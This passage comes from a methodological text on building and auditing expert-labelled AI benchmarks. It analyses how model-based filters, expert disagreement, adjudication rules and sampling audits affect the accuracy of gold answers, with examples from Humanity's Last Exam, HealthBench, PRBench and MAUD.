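Both rules should leave cleaner labels, because a wrong label survives only if every expert either misses the error or is talked out of objecting. But requiring unanimity can also remove most contested items and some clear ones. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 items are clear and 200 are contested. Three experts work independently, and each approves the labels of 97% of clear items and 60% of contested ones. A unanimity rule then keeps about 730 clear items and 43 contested ones, so the contested share falls from 20% to less than 6%. About 70 clear items are lost because at least one expert rejected the label by mistake.

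The rule also inflates any later measure of agreement. In this example, two experts would give the same verdict on 86% of the original items. The three who did the filtering agree on 100% of the surviving items, because the rule keeps only items they agree on. Even new experts would agree on about 92% of them. A project should therefore calculate raw agreement and kappa before it excludes any items, because figures calculated afterwards reflect the filter more than the difficulty of the work.

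Contested items matter because people often consult professionals about such cases. Most people already know that they may not deceive their clients, but if a fund manager asks how to present a bad quarter in the best light, compliance officers could reasonably disagree about how much help is acceptable. TRIDENT also contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A high score is evidence that a model refuses flagrant requests, but not that it judges less obvious ones correctly.

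### Keeping only what models get wrong

A benchmark cannot rank models that all pass it, so many projects test each question on current models and drop the ones the models solve. BigFinanceBench did this before its expert review. But this filter keeps questions with wrong gold answers along with the hard ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items (5%) have wrong gold answers, and that models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound items and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty items if the models never give the same wrong answer as the author. Of the 240 items left, 21% have wrong gold answers, so a perfect model could score only 79%.

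If p is the share of wrong gold answers at the start and a is the share of sound items that the models solve, then:

wrong share after the filter = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The better the models, the worse the result:

| Sound items that models solve | Sound items kept | Wrong items kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

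Testing against more models, like testing against stronger ones, raises the share of faulty items among those that remain if one correct response is enough to remove an item, because each extra model solves a few more sound questions. A filter that was tolerable with 2024 models could therefore keep mostly faulty items when a project repeats it with much stronger models.

Reviewers who work after the filter have a much harder job. At the detection and repair rates from the main rejection-loop example, a set that starts with 5% wrong answers ends with 2.1%, while one that starts with 21% ends with 7.6%. The detection and repair rates may also be too optimistic here, since difficult questions are harder to check.

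If several models miss an item and all give the same alternative answer, a reviewer should investigate that answer before approving the author's. If the reviewer then corrects the gold answer, the project needs to retest the item, because the models may have been right and the question may be easy.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It covers more than a hundred subjects, including law. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and biology and medicine together make up 11%. Although it is not a legal, medical or financial benchmark, its review is unusually well documented, and outsiders have checked the results.

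*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors if the project accepted a question. An exact-answer question went to human review only if every tested model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. The project logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went to human review. This screening therefore removed about 81% of attempts, close to the 80% in the example above, although some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

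Human review had two rounds. In the first, people with graduate degrees in the subject reviewed each question one to three times and helped its author improve it. In the second, the organizers and reviewers they had trained chose the questions to include. Before this final approval, 6,000 candidates remained, according to the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organizations and their contributors.

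The weak point was a rule, reported by Phan and colleagues, that reviewers did not have to verify a worked solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers concentrated instead on whether the question met the guidelines. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes this as an instruction to spend no more than five minutes on each solution, which is stricter than the rule Phan and colleagues report. But even under the milder version, reviewers did not have to fully verify the answers that most needed it, because a question that defeats leading models will often take an expert more than five minutes to check.

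In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using its own literature-searching agent and independent experts, it estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted directly with published evidence. Ríos puts the number of questions at 321 and says that about half of the answers had support in the literature, while about a fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

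One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The exam gave one hour as the answer and cited an American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the standard as allowing one hour only for single-dose vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. A reviewer could have found this problem by reading the relevant passage of the standard, but not by checking whether the question was precise and had a short answer.

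The exam's makers responded by reviewing biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Counting a question as disputed when even one expert dissented would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, after two rounds of auditing and corrections. The preprint gives 300 questions per round and the *Nature* version gives 200, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 or 5 percentage points, depending on which sample size is correct.

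The makers have a good argument for using several reviewers, because in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. They also let contributors respond to objections, which is fair, though contributors with prize money and co-authorship at stake have a reason to defend a bad answer. Their other two arguments are weaker. They say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders will struggle to verify in the literature. That may explain a conflict with published work, but it also means that reviewers could not confirm those answers, and the makers advertise the benchmark's solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". They add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but the wording of those questions should make that clear.

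None of these percentages exactly measures the share of wrong gold answers, since an expert can be mistaken and a published paper can be out of date. But they are consistent with the expected effect of the model filter. If models solve 80% of sound questions, an error rate of 4% before the filter would rise to 17% after it, and a rate of 8% would rise to about 30%. This calculation leaves out the errors that human reviewers removed, and nobody seems to have audited the questions that the models solved, so it does not show how much of the error rate is due to the filter and how much to the light review.

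The most extensive repair so far comes from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution of each item separately, several models attempted the question up to eight times, and internal experts decided whether to accept it. For faulty but repairable items, two independent teams proposed corrections and the internal experts chose or combined them. The February 2026 version of the paper gives these counts:

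| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 641 | 26% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,170 | 47% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many of the 1,170 revisions fixed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so fewer than 1,170 gold answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues report each model's gain on all the text-only questions and on the subset whose question or answer they changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the subset, which implies that the subset was about 26% of the total. Most of the other models' gains imply nearly the same share. Some of the changes corrected only notation, but others corrected plain mistakes. One medical item had located the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements) in the reticular formation, and the corrected answer is the midbrain.

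After the repair, seven models scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the full set of text questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 7 points to 5. The repair broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. The original exam was therefore nearly as good for ranking the models, but its scores made them look further from expert level than they were.

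Part of the rise may come from the repair method. The models that proposed corrections could see earlier model responses, so if the experts anchored on these proposals, the new gold answers would favor models in general. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts and did not count agreement among models as proof, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Keeping only what models agree on

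Some projects keep an item only if several models reach the gold answer. A mismatch often exposes a careless error before any expert has to read the item. CrossLex, for example, has three models check its items before the legal reviewers see them. When used as a strict filter, however, this check removes many of the items that best distinguish good models from weak ones.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong gold answers, and that 700 of the sound items are easy and 250 are hard. Each of three models answers easy items correctly 95% of the time and hard items 40% of the time. If the models' mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 600 easy items but only 16 hard ones. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, so more hard items would survive in practice, but the benchmark would still become much easier. The filter will discard an expert's correct question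 about an obscure exception in tax law if the models do not know the exception.

The filter does remove errors. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong answers are slips that no model repeats, and the other 10 come from a misconception that all three models share. Only those 10 survive, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.6%. But a model that answers those items correctly loses a point on each, while a model with the same misconception gains one. Models trained on much of the same text can easily share such mistakes, particularly when a rule has changed and most of that text predates the change.

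The outdated rheumatic fever item in AusClinBench would probably have failed this filter, because most models gave the current rule. But if a guideline changed only last month, the author and all three models might still follow the old version and agree on the same wrong answer, so the item would pass. Agreement is even weaker evidence when one of those models, or a closely related one, drafted the gold answer.

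It is better to use the models' responses to decide how much checking an item gets. Zhai and colleagues treated consistent failure by strong models as a possible reason for experts to recheck an item, so a hard question stays in the benchmark if they confirm its answer. Items on which every model agrees can get a lighter review, but a random sample of them should get the full one. Experts need that sample to find errors that the models share.

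### Reporting what the filters removed

For each filter, a project should report how many items went in and came out, by topic. It should also name the models it used, with their versions, because their later scores are not comparable with those of other models. In Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, but the questions had been selected partly because both models had answered them incorrectly. A filter based on agreement instead raises its models' scores, since they have already answered every surviving item correctly.

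Projects should publish discarded items where copyright and privacy allow, with the reason for each and the experts' individual votes. The risk of leaking the test is a weaker reason to withhold discarded items than accepted ones, because discarded items no longer count towards anyone's score, though a project may have to withhold those that closely resemble accepted items. The reasons should distinguish between items that were wrong and could not be repaired, items on which experts disagreed, and items that models solved. An auditor could then check a sample of the easy items that a difficulty filter removed and find out whether they really had fewer errors than the hard ones that stayed.

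Projects can keep contested items available as a separate set. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 uncertain items, recording why each was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. A project can then give each model one score on the agreed items and another that includes the contested ones. It should state how it scored the contested items, for instance by the majority view or by accepting any answer an expert defended.

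The two scores can lead to different choices. Suppose model A gets 90% of 800 agreed items and 60% of 200 contested ones right, while model B gets 88% and 75%. A leads by 2 points on the agreed items, but B leads overall, by 85.4% to 84%. A hospital that wants a tool for routine coding questions might reasonably pick A, while one that wants help with difficult treatment decisions should look closely at B. If the project had deleted the contested items, the second hospital would not have seen B's advantage on them.

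## Settling disagreement between experts

Knowing why experts disagreed helps an organizer decide whether to repair an item, delete it or move it to a contested set. The organizer can't tell from the votes alone whether, for example, one doctor misread a decimal point or the two doctors treat the same kind of patient differently.

### Four causes, and which of them rework can cure

A slip is a mistake that an expert would admit as soon as someone pointed it out, such as reading revenue from the wrong year's column. If the author slipped, the gold answer is corrected in rework. If the reviewer slipped, they withdraw the rejection and the item stays unchanged.

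Experts also disagree when an item lacks information they need, because they make different assumptions about what is missing. Lawyers in Shanghai and San Francisco will give different answers about the 16-year-old's online membership until the item's author names a jurisdiction. Reworking the item resolves the disagreement if someone identifies the missing information.

An ambiguous guideline or rubric also leads experts to disagree. If a criterion requires a response to warn about bleeding, one doctor may accept a general warning about side effects and another may not. Reworking the items helps only after the organizer has clarified the wording.

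When experts have the same facts and instructions, have made no slips and still disagree, they differ in professional judgement. Reworking the question can remove this disagreement only by changing what it asks, for instance from which treatment is best to which treatment a named guideline recommends. The new question is easier to mark, but it tests knowledge of the guideline instead of judgement.

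Few projects count the causes of their experts' disagreements. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) comes close. It studied AI answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions from hospital records. They agreed on 65.2%, a senior haematologist decided 28.6%, and the team excluded the other 6.2%. Of the disagreements that the haematologist decided, 39.2% were between equivalent answers, 36.4% made no clinical difference, 8.4% were clinically significant, and 7.0% came from an ambiguous question or evidence. A stricter answer format might have prevented many of these disagreements.

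In law, differences of judgement may be more common. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), which classifies the arguments in court decisions, reports that most disagreements between annotators were reasonable and clear mistakes were rare. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law judged whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it, and agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 examples (kappa 0.33). The paper relates this disagreement to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a rule's "core" of clear cases and its "penumbra", where its application is uncertain.

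Clearer instructions resolve only some disagreements. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), legal experts graded answers to 150 questions about contracts in two ways. They rated whole answers on a five-point scale, and they marked each point separately after software had split the answers into single points. Agreement on correctness was 77% with the scale and 88% with the split answers, though the change of scoring method may account for part of the gain. Agreement on relevance hardly differed, at 53% and 54%. Lawyers can check whether a contract contains a term, but how much a client needs to hear about it is a matter of opinion.

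### What divides physicians in HealthBench

The most detailed evidence on why experts disagree comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether model responses met particular criteria, and published their verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of one response and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

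Borgohain and Mariathas first looked at where the variation in the verdicts comes from. Variance measures how much the verdicts, "met" or "not met", differ from one another, and a statistical model can divide it among possible sources:

- Differences between physicians account for 2.4%. Some are stricter than others, but not by much. Taking out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.
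- Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, because some are harder to meet than others.
- The remaining 81.8% belongs to neither source.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as inconsistency in how physicians judge individual cases. That overstates the inconsistency, because the remainder also includes differences in quality between responses, on which physicians may agree. By a rough calculation, about 60% of the total variance comes from different verdicts on the same case. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. The 60% includes both settled differences of opinion and verdicts that a physician might reverse a week later, and the data cannot separate them because no physician judged the same case twice.

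The more useful result concerns uncertainty. For some of the conversations, other physicians had recorded whether any uncertainty came from missing context or unclear wording, which more information could resolve, or only from medicine itself. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 such cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
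|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for missing context and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, for no uncertainty, which gives the ratio of about 2.5. Physicians disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or the wording was unclear, and no more often than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain.

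The second finding is surprising, but doctors can agree that the evidence on a question is thin, and they may well then agree on whether a response admits the uncertainty. The St. Gallen panel had to choose a treatment, and its votes split when the evidence was thin. The HealthBench result therefore applies to judging responses against criteria, and organizers should not assume that it holds when experts have to write a single gold answer.

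Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could still be large. If disagreement in the 3,420 cases with missing context or unclear wording fell to 13.2%, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, or nearly a third fewer disagreements.

Nobody added the missing information and asked the physicians again, so it is unknown whether better-written items would achieve this. Some HealthBench criteria test whether a response asks for more context, and these may be hard to judge for other reasons. In 94% of cases only two physicians voted, so a disagreement is a tie and doesn't show which view is more common. Even so, checking for missing information takes little work, and an organizer should do it before concluding that experts hold different views.

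### How PRBench can have both 93.9% approval and a kappa of 0.589

Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to HealthBench for law and finance. Its 182 professional contributors produced 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 rubric criteria in total. The legal contributors had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed and edited each task and sent feedback to its author.

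At the end, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. In a separate exercise, two experts judged whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks met each criterion. Their kappa for agreement was only 0.589.

Part of the gap arises because the 93.9% is a raw percentage, while kappa is corrected for chance. If the responses met about 60% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 would correspond to raw agreement of about 80%. The gap was wider in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Two reviewers assessed criteria that a physician had already selected and edited, and their raw agreement was 93.7% with a kappa close to zero.

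The two PRBench exercises also covered different judgments: whether a criterion is fair, and whether a response meets it. One PRBench task is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, and a criterion requires at least two payment-timing tactics from a list that includes holding back non-urgent payments. Most bankers would approve that criterion. But if a response advises the bank to "manage outgoing cash carefully", one grader may count that as holding back payments and another may not, even though both think the criterion is fair.

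Experts seem to disagree most about responses that are broadly plausible but leave something implicit. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions. The strongest disagreements between them often involved responses that left implicit when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. Rubric writers can reduce these disputes by adding an example of a response that only just meets the criterion and one that only just fails.

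The validation was also a shown-answer review, which tends to raise approval. The 93.9% is decent evidence that few criteria are plainly wrong, but if the check covered the whole set, about 1,200 criteria are disputed, or roughly one per task. The approval rate also doesn't measure whether two professionals would grade a response alike, so the 0.589 is a better guide to how far to trust a PRBench score.

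### Ways to settle a disagreement

Majority vote takes little effort and corrects random slips well, as long as each expert is right more often than wrong. It works badly when an error is easy to miss. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) examined chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The first readers included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, and GPT-5 also searched the answers for errors. Medical experts or professional fact-checkers then judged the disputed passages. On average, a first reader flagged only about a fifth of the errors that the medical experts later confirmed.

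At that rate, if three readers missed errors independently, at least one would notice a given error about half of the time, but two or more would notice it only about 11% of the time. A majority vote would therefore leave uncorrected most errors that a reader had found. An objection backed by a source should trigger a check even if only one reader raises it.

Experts can also settle disagreements through discussion. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* limits this to routine disagreements and has annotators record their reasons. Disputes about core legal concepts go to the project lead or a specialist, and the team adds them to a file of difficult issues. Organizers should also keep the votes from before the discussion, because without them nobody can tell whether experts who changed their answers were persuaded or just deferred to others.

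A senior adjudicator can always settle a disagreement, but the answer then depends on one person's judgment. In the French study, a third annotator decided all 339 disputed examples, which were a third of the labels. In the myeloma study, the senior haematologist who settled the disagreements had also drafted the questions and trained the oncologists. After adjudication, an AI system gave a different answer from the reference in 115 of the 469 remaining items. A senior haematologist reviewed these 115 and found 11 errors in the reference. In another 39, the system's answer was acceptable or the matter was ambiguous. The reference may contain more than 11 errors, because the review did not cover the items on which the system matched it.

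Adjudicators also disagree with each other. When Cecil and Freedman gave the same passages to two medical experts, the experts' verdicts matched 81% of the time. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Both rates were only slightly better than chance because most of the passages contained errors. After reading the earlier comments, some adjudicators reported an error they had not seen at first, perhaps because the comment was right or perhaps because it was merely persuasive. Cecil and Freedman cannot tell careless mistakes from true disagreement in their data.

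An adjudicator should be someone who did not write or review the item, and should decide before reading the experts' arguments. It also helps to allow the verdicts "both answers are defensible" and "both are wrong". The arbiter in *Mining Legal Arguments* had to choose one of the annotators' labels, so could not correct a mistake they shared.

Another method is to list several acceptable answers. This is clearly right when the answers are equivalent, as they were in 39.2% of the settled disputes in the myeloma study. For open questions, a rubric can also reward sound analysis. In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use about 12,500 rubric criteria for 850 questions on Chinese legal practice. They argue that legal questions seldom have a single correct answer, so they prioritize sound reasoning over having several experts label the same item. Of their 39 legal experts, 17 senior annotators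 led the validation, and each item took three hours on average.

In one example, a couple divorce on paper, go on living together and win a lottery. The rubric gives 10 points for the conclusion, 20 for the facts, 30 for the analysis and 20 for the statutes. One response earned full marks for its conclusion but scored 49 out of 80 overall. It cited one relevant article of the Civil Code and omitted another. A judge scoring the same response without the rubric gave it 76.5.

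This is a better test of legal work than marking the conclusion alone, but experts can still disagree about the answer. The rubric still requires the conclusion that each partner owns half of the winnings, and a response earns credit for reasoning only if its steps follow the prescribed order. A lawyer who reached a defensible result by different reasoning would lose points. Shi, Liu and colleagues also chose the senior annotators partly because their thinking matched the researchers', so agreement among them is weak evidence that other lawyers would approve the rubrics.

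The last option is to keep every vote. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 invented extracts from the technical documentation of AI systems. Three legal experts scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. They came from a team of six, made up of students, graduates and qualified lawyers. The dataset includes all 360 scores with the experts' reasons, and the benchmark compares models with the experts' median score.

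Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits scales and groups of raters, was 0.651. Excluding two annotators, one much harsher than average and one more lenient, would have raised it to 0.786. Marino and colleagues were right to keep both, because removing annotators after seeing their scores makes agreement look better without showing that the annotators were wrong.

The experts disagreed most over a credit-scoring system, which one scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers 1 gets the largest possible error, even though one of the three experts gave the same score. Because each expert's score and reasons are public, not just the median, readers can check whether the dissenting expert found a real violation or misread the extract.

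### One answer or several

One argument for forcing a single answer is that courts have to rule and doctors have to prescribe, so a benchmark that accepts every view may reward models for advice that nobody could act on. A single answer also makes scores easy to compute and compare. Some disagreement is also just error, and if two of three reviewers overlook a repealed statute, recording a two-to-one split treats their mistake as a professional opinion.

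In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. They agreed poorly on all eight, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where errors can do the most harm.

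In interviews, the psychiatrists appeared to have different but coherent priorities. One looked first at possible harm, another at whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third at cultural context. One said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues conclude that adjudication would force someone to abandon a legitimate clinical philosophy, and that averaging the ratings would represent nobody's view. They recommend asking experts to state their approach in advance and keeping their ratings separate.

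Their clearest example is less conclusive than they suggest. Psychiatrists rated how well each response made clear the limits of AI. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly say that they came from an AI and not a professional, while another accepted responses that merely referred the user to professional help. A sentence in the rubric could have settled which standard applied. The psychiatrists might still have disagreed about whether it was right, but the organizer would have chosen it openly and readers could have objected to it.

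A single answer is fair when a statute, a filing or a declared policy settles the matter, and the item should name that authority. Without one, a court's ruling or a doctor's prescription is still a choice among defensible options, and a benchmark has no good reason to mark the others wrong. Keeping disagreements in the data does risk preserving errors, so the organizer should first correct slips, fill gaps in the items and clarify the instructions, then have experts vote again independently. Any disagreement that remains should stay in the data.

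Scoring can reflect how experts split without accepting every answer. Under one common rule for script concordance tests, the most popular answer earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to their votes. For the credit-scoring extract, an answer of 5 would earn one point, 1 would earn half a point, and 2, 3 and 4 would earn nothing. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) takes a simpler approach, combining its physicians' votes into a consensus label and recording how much they disagreed.

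Small panels limit both approaches. Suppose that 60% of a profession would choose one answer and 40% another. The majority of a random panel of three would favor the less popular answer 35% of the time, and the majority of a panel of fifteen would still do so 21% of the time. Keeping the votes shows the reader when a gold answer was decided by a single vote, but it does not make a panel of three representative.

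## Estimating the errors left after review

Experts can settle every disagreement and still leave wrong gold answers in a benchmark, because nobody questions the answers they agree on. The review log does not record these errors, so specialists need to audit a random sample of the finished items to estimate the residual error rate, which is the share of items whose gold answer is still wrong or unsupported.

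### A random sample and its margin of error

The auditors should have taken no part in writing or reviewing the items, since a reviewer who has approved an outdated rule once will probably approve it again. A program should draw the sample from the final version and give every item the same chance of selection. Before the audit starts, the organizer should write down what counts as an error, because awkward wording and a wrong answer affect scores differently. If the auditors cannot judge some items, the organizer should report how many instead of leaving them out, since these may be the hardest and the most likely to be wrong.

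If the auditors find 5 wrong answers in 100 items, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that:

| Items checked | Errors found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the error rate requires checking roughly four times as many items. The interval is somewhat narrower when the sample is a large part of the benchmark, because fewer items remain unchecked. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that checking 100 items from a set of 1,000 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points around an error rate of 5%, and about 5.5 points around a rate of 10%. They found that few projects reported an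 error rate, and those that did gave no interval.

Klie and colleagues also warn against the interval that most statistics courses teach, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n the sample size. It works badly when errors are rare. If the auditors find no errors in 100 items, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the unchecked items may contain errors. The table uses exact intervals, which avoid this problem.

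If a random sample of n gold answers contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation called the rule of three. For example, if 3% of the gold answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free sample of 100 therefore allows an error rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 error-free items.

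An organizer who only has to decide whether to release the benchmark can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that gives a pass or a fail. For example, the organizer might release the benchmark only if auditors find at most 2 wrong answers in 124 random items. A benchmark with 5% wrong answers would then pass only about 5% of the time, while one with 1% would pass 87% of the time. The auditors can stop as soon as they find a third error. Klie and colleagues calculate that the most efficient plans can cut the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating an interval with comparable guarantees. But a pass does not give readers the error rate, which they need to interpret a score.

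### Several items from one document

These calculations assume that an error in one item says nothing about the next. That assumption fails when several items share a contract, a patient record or a set of accounts, because an author who misreads a clause may get every question about it wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of items from each document. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the same document are unrelated and 1 if all the items from a document are right or wrong together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, although errors in gold answers may cluster differently from students' results.

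If ρ is 0.2, 100 items from 10 contracts give as much information as 36 independent items, while 100 items from 50 contracts give as much as 83. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* describes a national health survey designed on the same principle, that adding places to the sample is more efficient than examining more people in each. Extra answers about the same contract add less information than their number suggests, although an auditor who has spent two hours reading it will want to check them all.

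*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023), an early legal benchmark, contains 39,231 multiple-choice examples from 152 agreements for the purchase of American public companies. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled the agreements in teams of three, which had to reach a consensus or ask an experienced mergers lawyer. An experienced lawyer then reviewed every student label, and a panel of three to five settled the questions that reviewers referred to it. The lawyers recall agreeing with the students about 80% of the time, which would have left them many labels to correct, but the project did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement.

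After the review, a mergers attorney from outside the project answered the questions on "material adverse effect" for 10 randomly chosen agreements. These questions are about which events would be bad enough to let the buyer withdraw, and they are among the hardest in the benchmark. The attorney disagreed with 3 of 440 labels (0.7%) and, after conferring with the annotation team, decided that the gold label was better in all three cases.

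Finding no errors in 440 labels would put the true error rate below 0.7% by the rule of three. But each agreement supplied 44 of the labels, so they may not be independent. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.3, the 440 labels are equivalent to 83 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.6%. If ρ is 0.2, it rises above 6%. The conversation was also one-sided, because the attorney heard the team's case for the three disputed labels but nobody argued against the other 437. The check is good evidence that most labels in this category are right, but it cannot establish that more than 99% are. It would have been more convincing if another outsider had decided the three disputes.

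### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Auditors, like reviewers, miss some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so the formula that estimates the share of wrong answers among submitted items works for an audit too. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it in terms of sensitivity, which here is the auditor's detection rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate:

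true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 rejects 10% of the sample. The true error rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 items, about 67 gold answers would be wrong. The auditor would catch 53 of them and also reject 47 correct answers, so nearly half of the rejections would be false alarms.

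When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the false rejection rate:

| False rejection rate | True rate if the auditor rejects 10% and catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 8% | 2.8% |

If the false rejection rate were above 10%, the formula would give a negative error rate, which would mean that at least one input is wrong or the sample was unusual.

The organizer can measure both rates with planted errors and known correct items, but the control set has to be large. If the audit covers 400 items and the two rates come from 50 planted errors and 100 correct items, the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 13% around the 6.7% estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 correct control items. Their own example is even less certain. They correct an HIV rate of 5.3% among pregnant women in East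 Africa to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the test's false positive rate had been measured on only 32 people without HIV. Even these intervals are approximate, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that this type of interval performs poorly.

A better way to remove the false alarms is to have another outside expert check every rejection against the source. If that expert recognises all the false alarms, specificity is effectively 1, and the formula becomes the confirmed error rate divided by the detection rate. In the example, 5.3% of the items would be confirmed errors, which again gives an estimate of 6.7% (5.3%/0.80). Checking the roughly 40 rejected items a second time would narrow the interval to about 4% to 10%.

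### Errors that two auditors both missed

If two auditors independently check the same items, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the errors that neither found, with no need for planted errors. Suppose that auditor A finds 12 errors and auditor B finds 10, with 6 in common. B caught 6 of the 12 errors that A found, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. B's 10 finds then imply about 20 errors in total:

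total errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the two auditors found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain undetected. In a sample of 200 items, the estimated error rate would be 10%, compared with the 8% that the auditors found.

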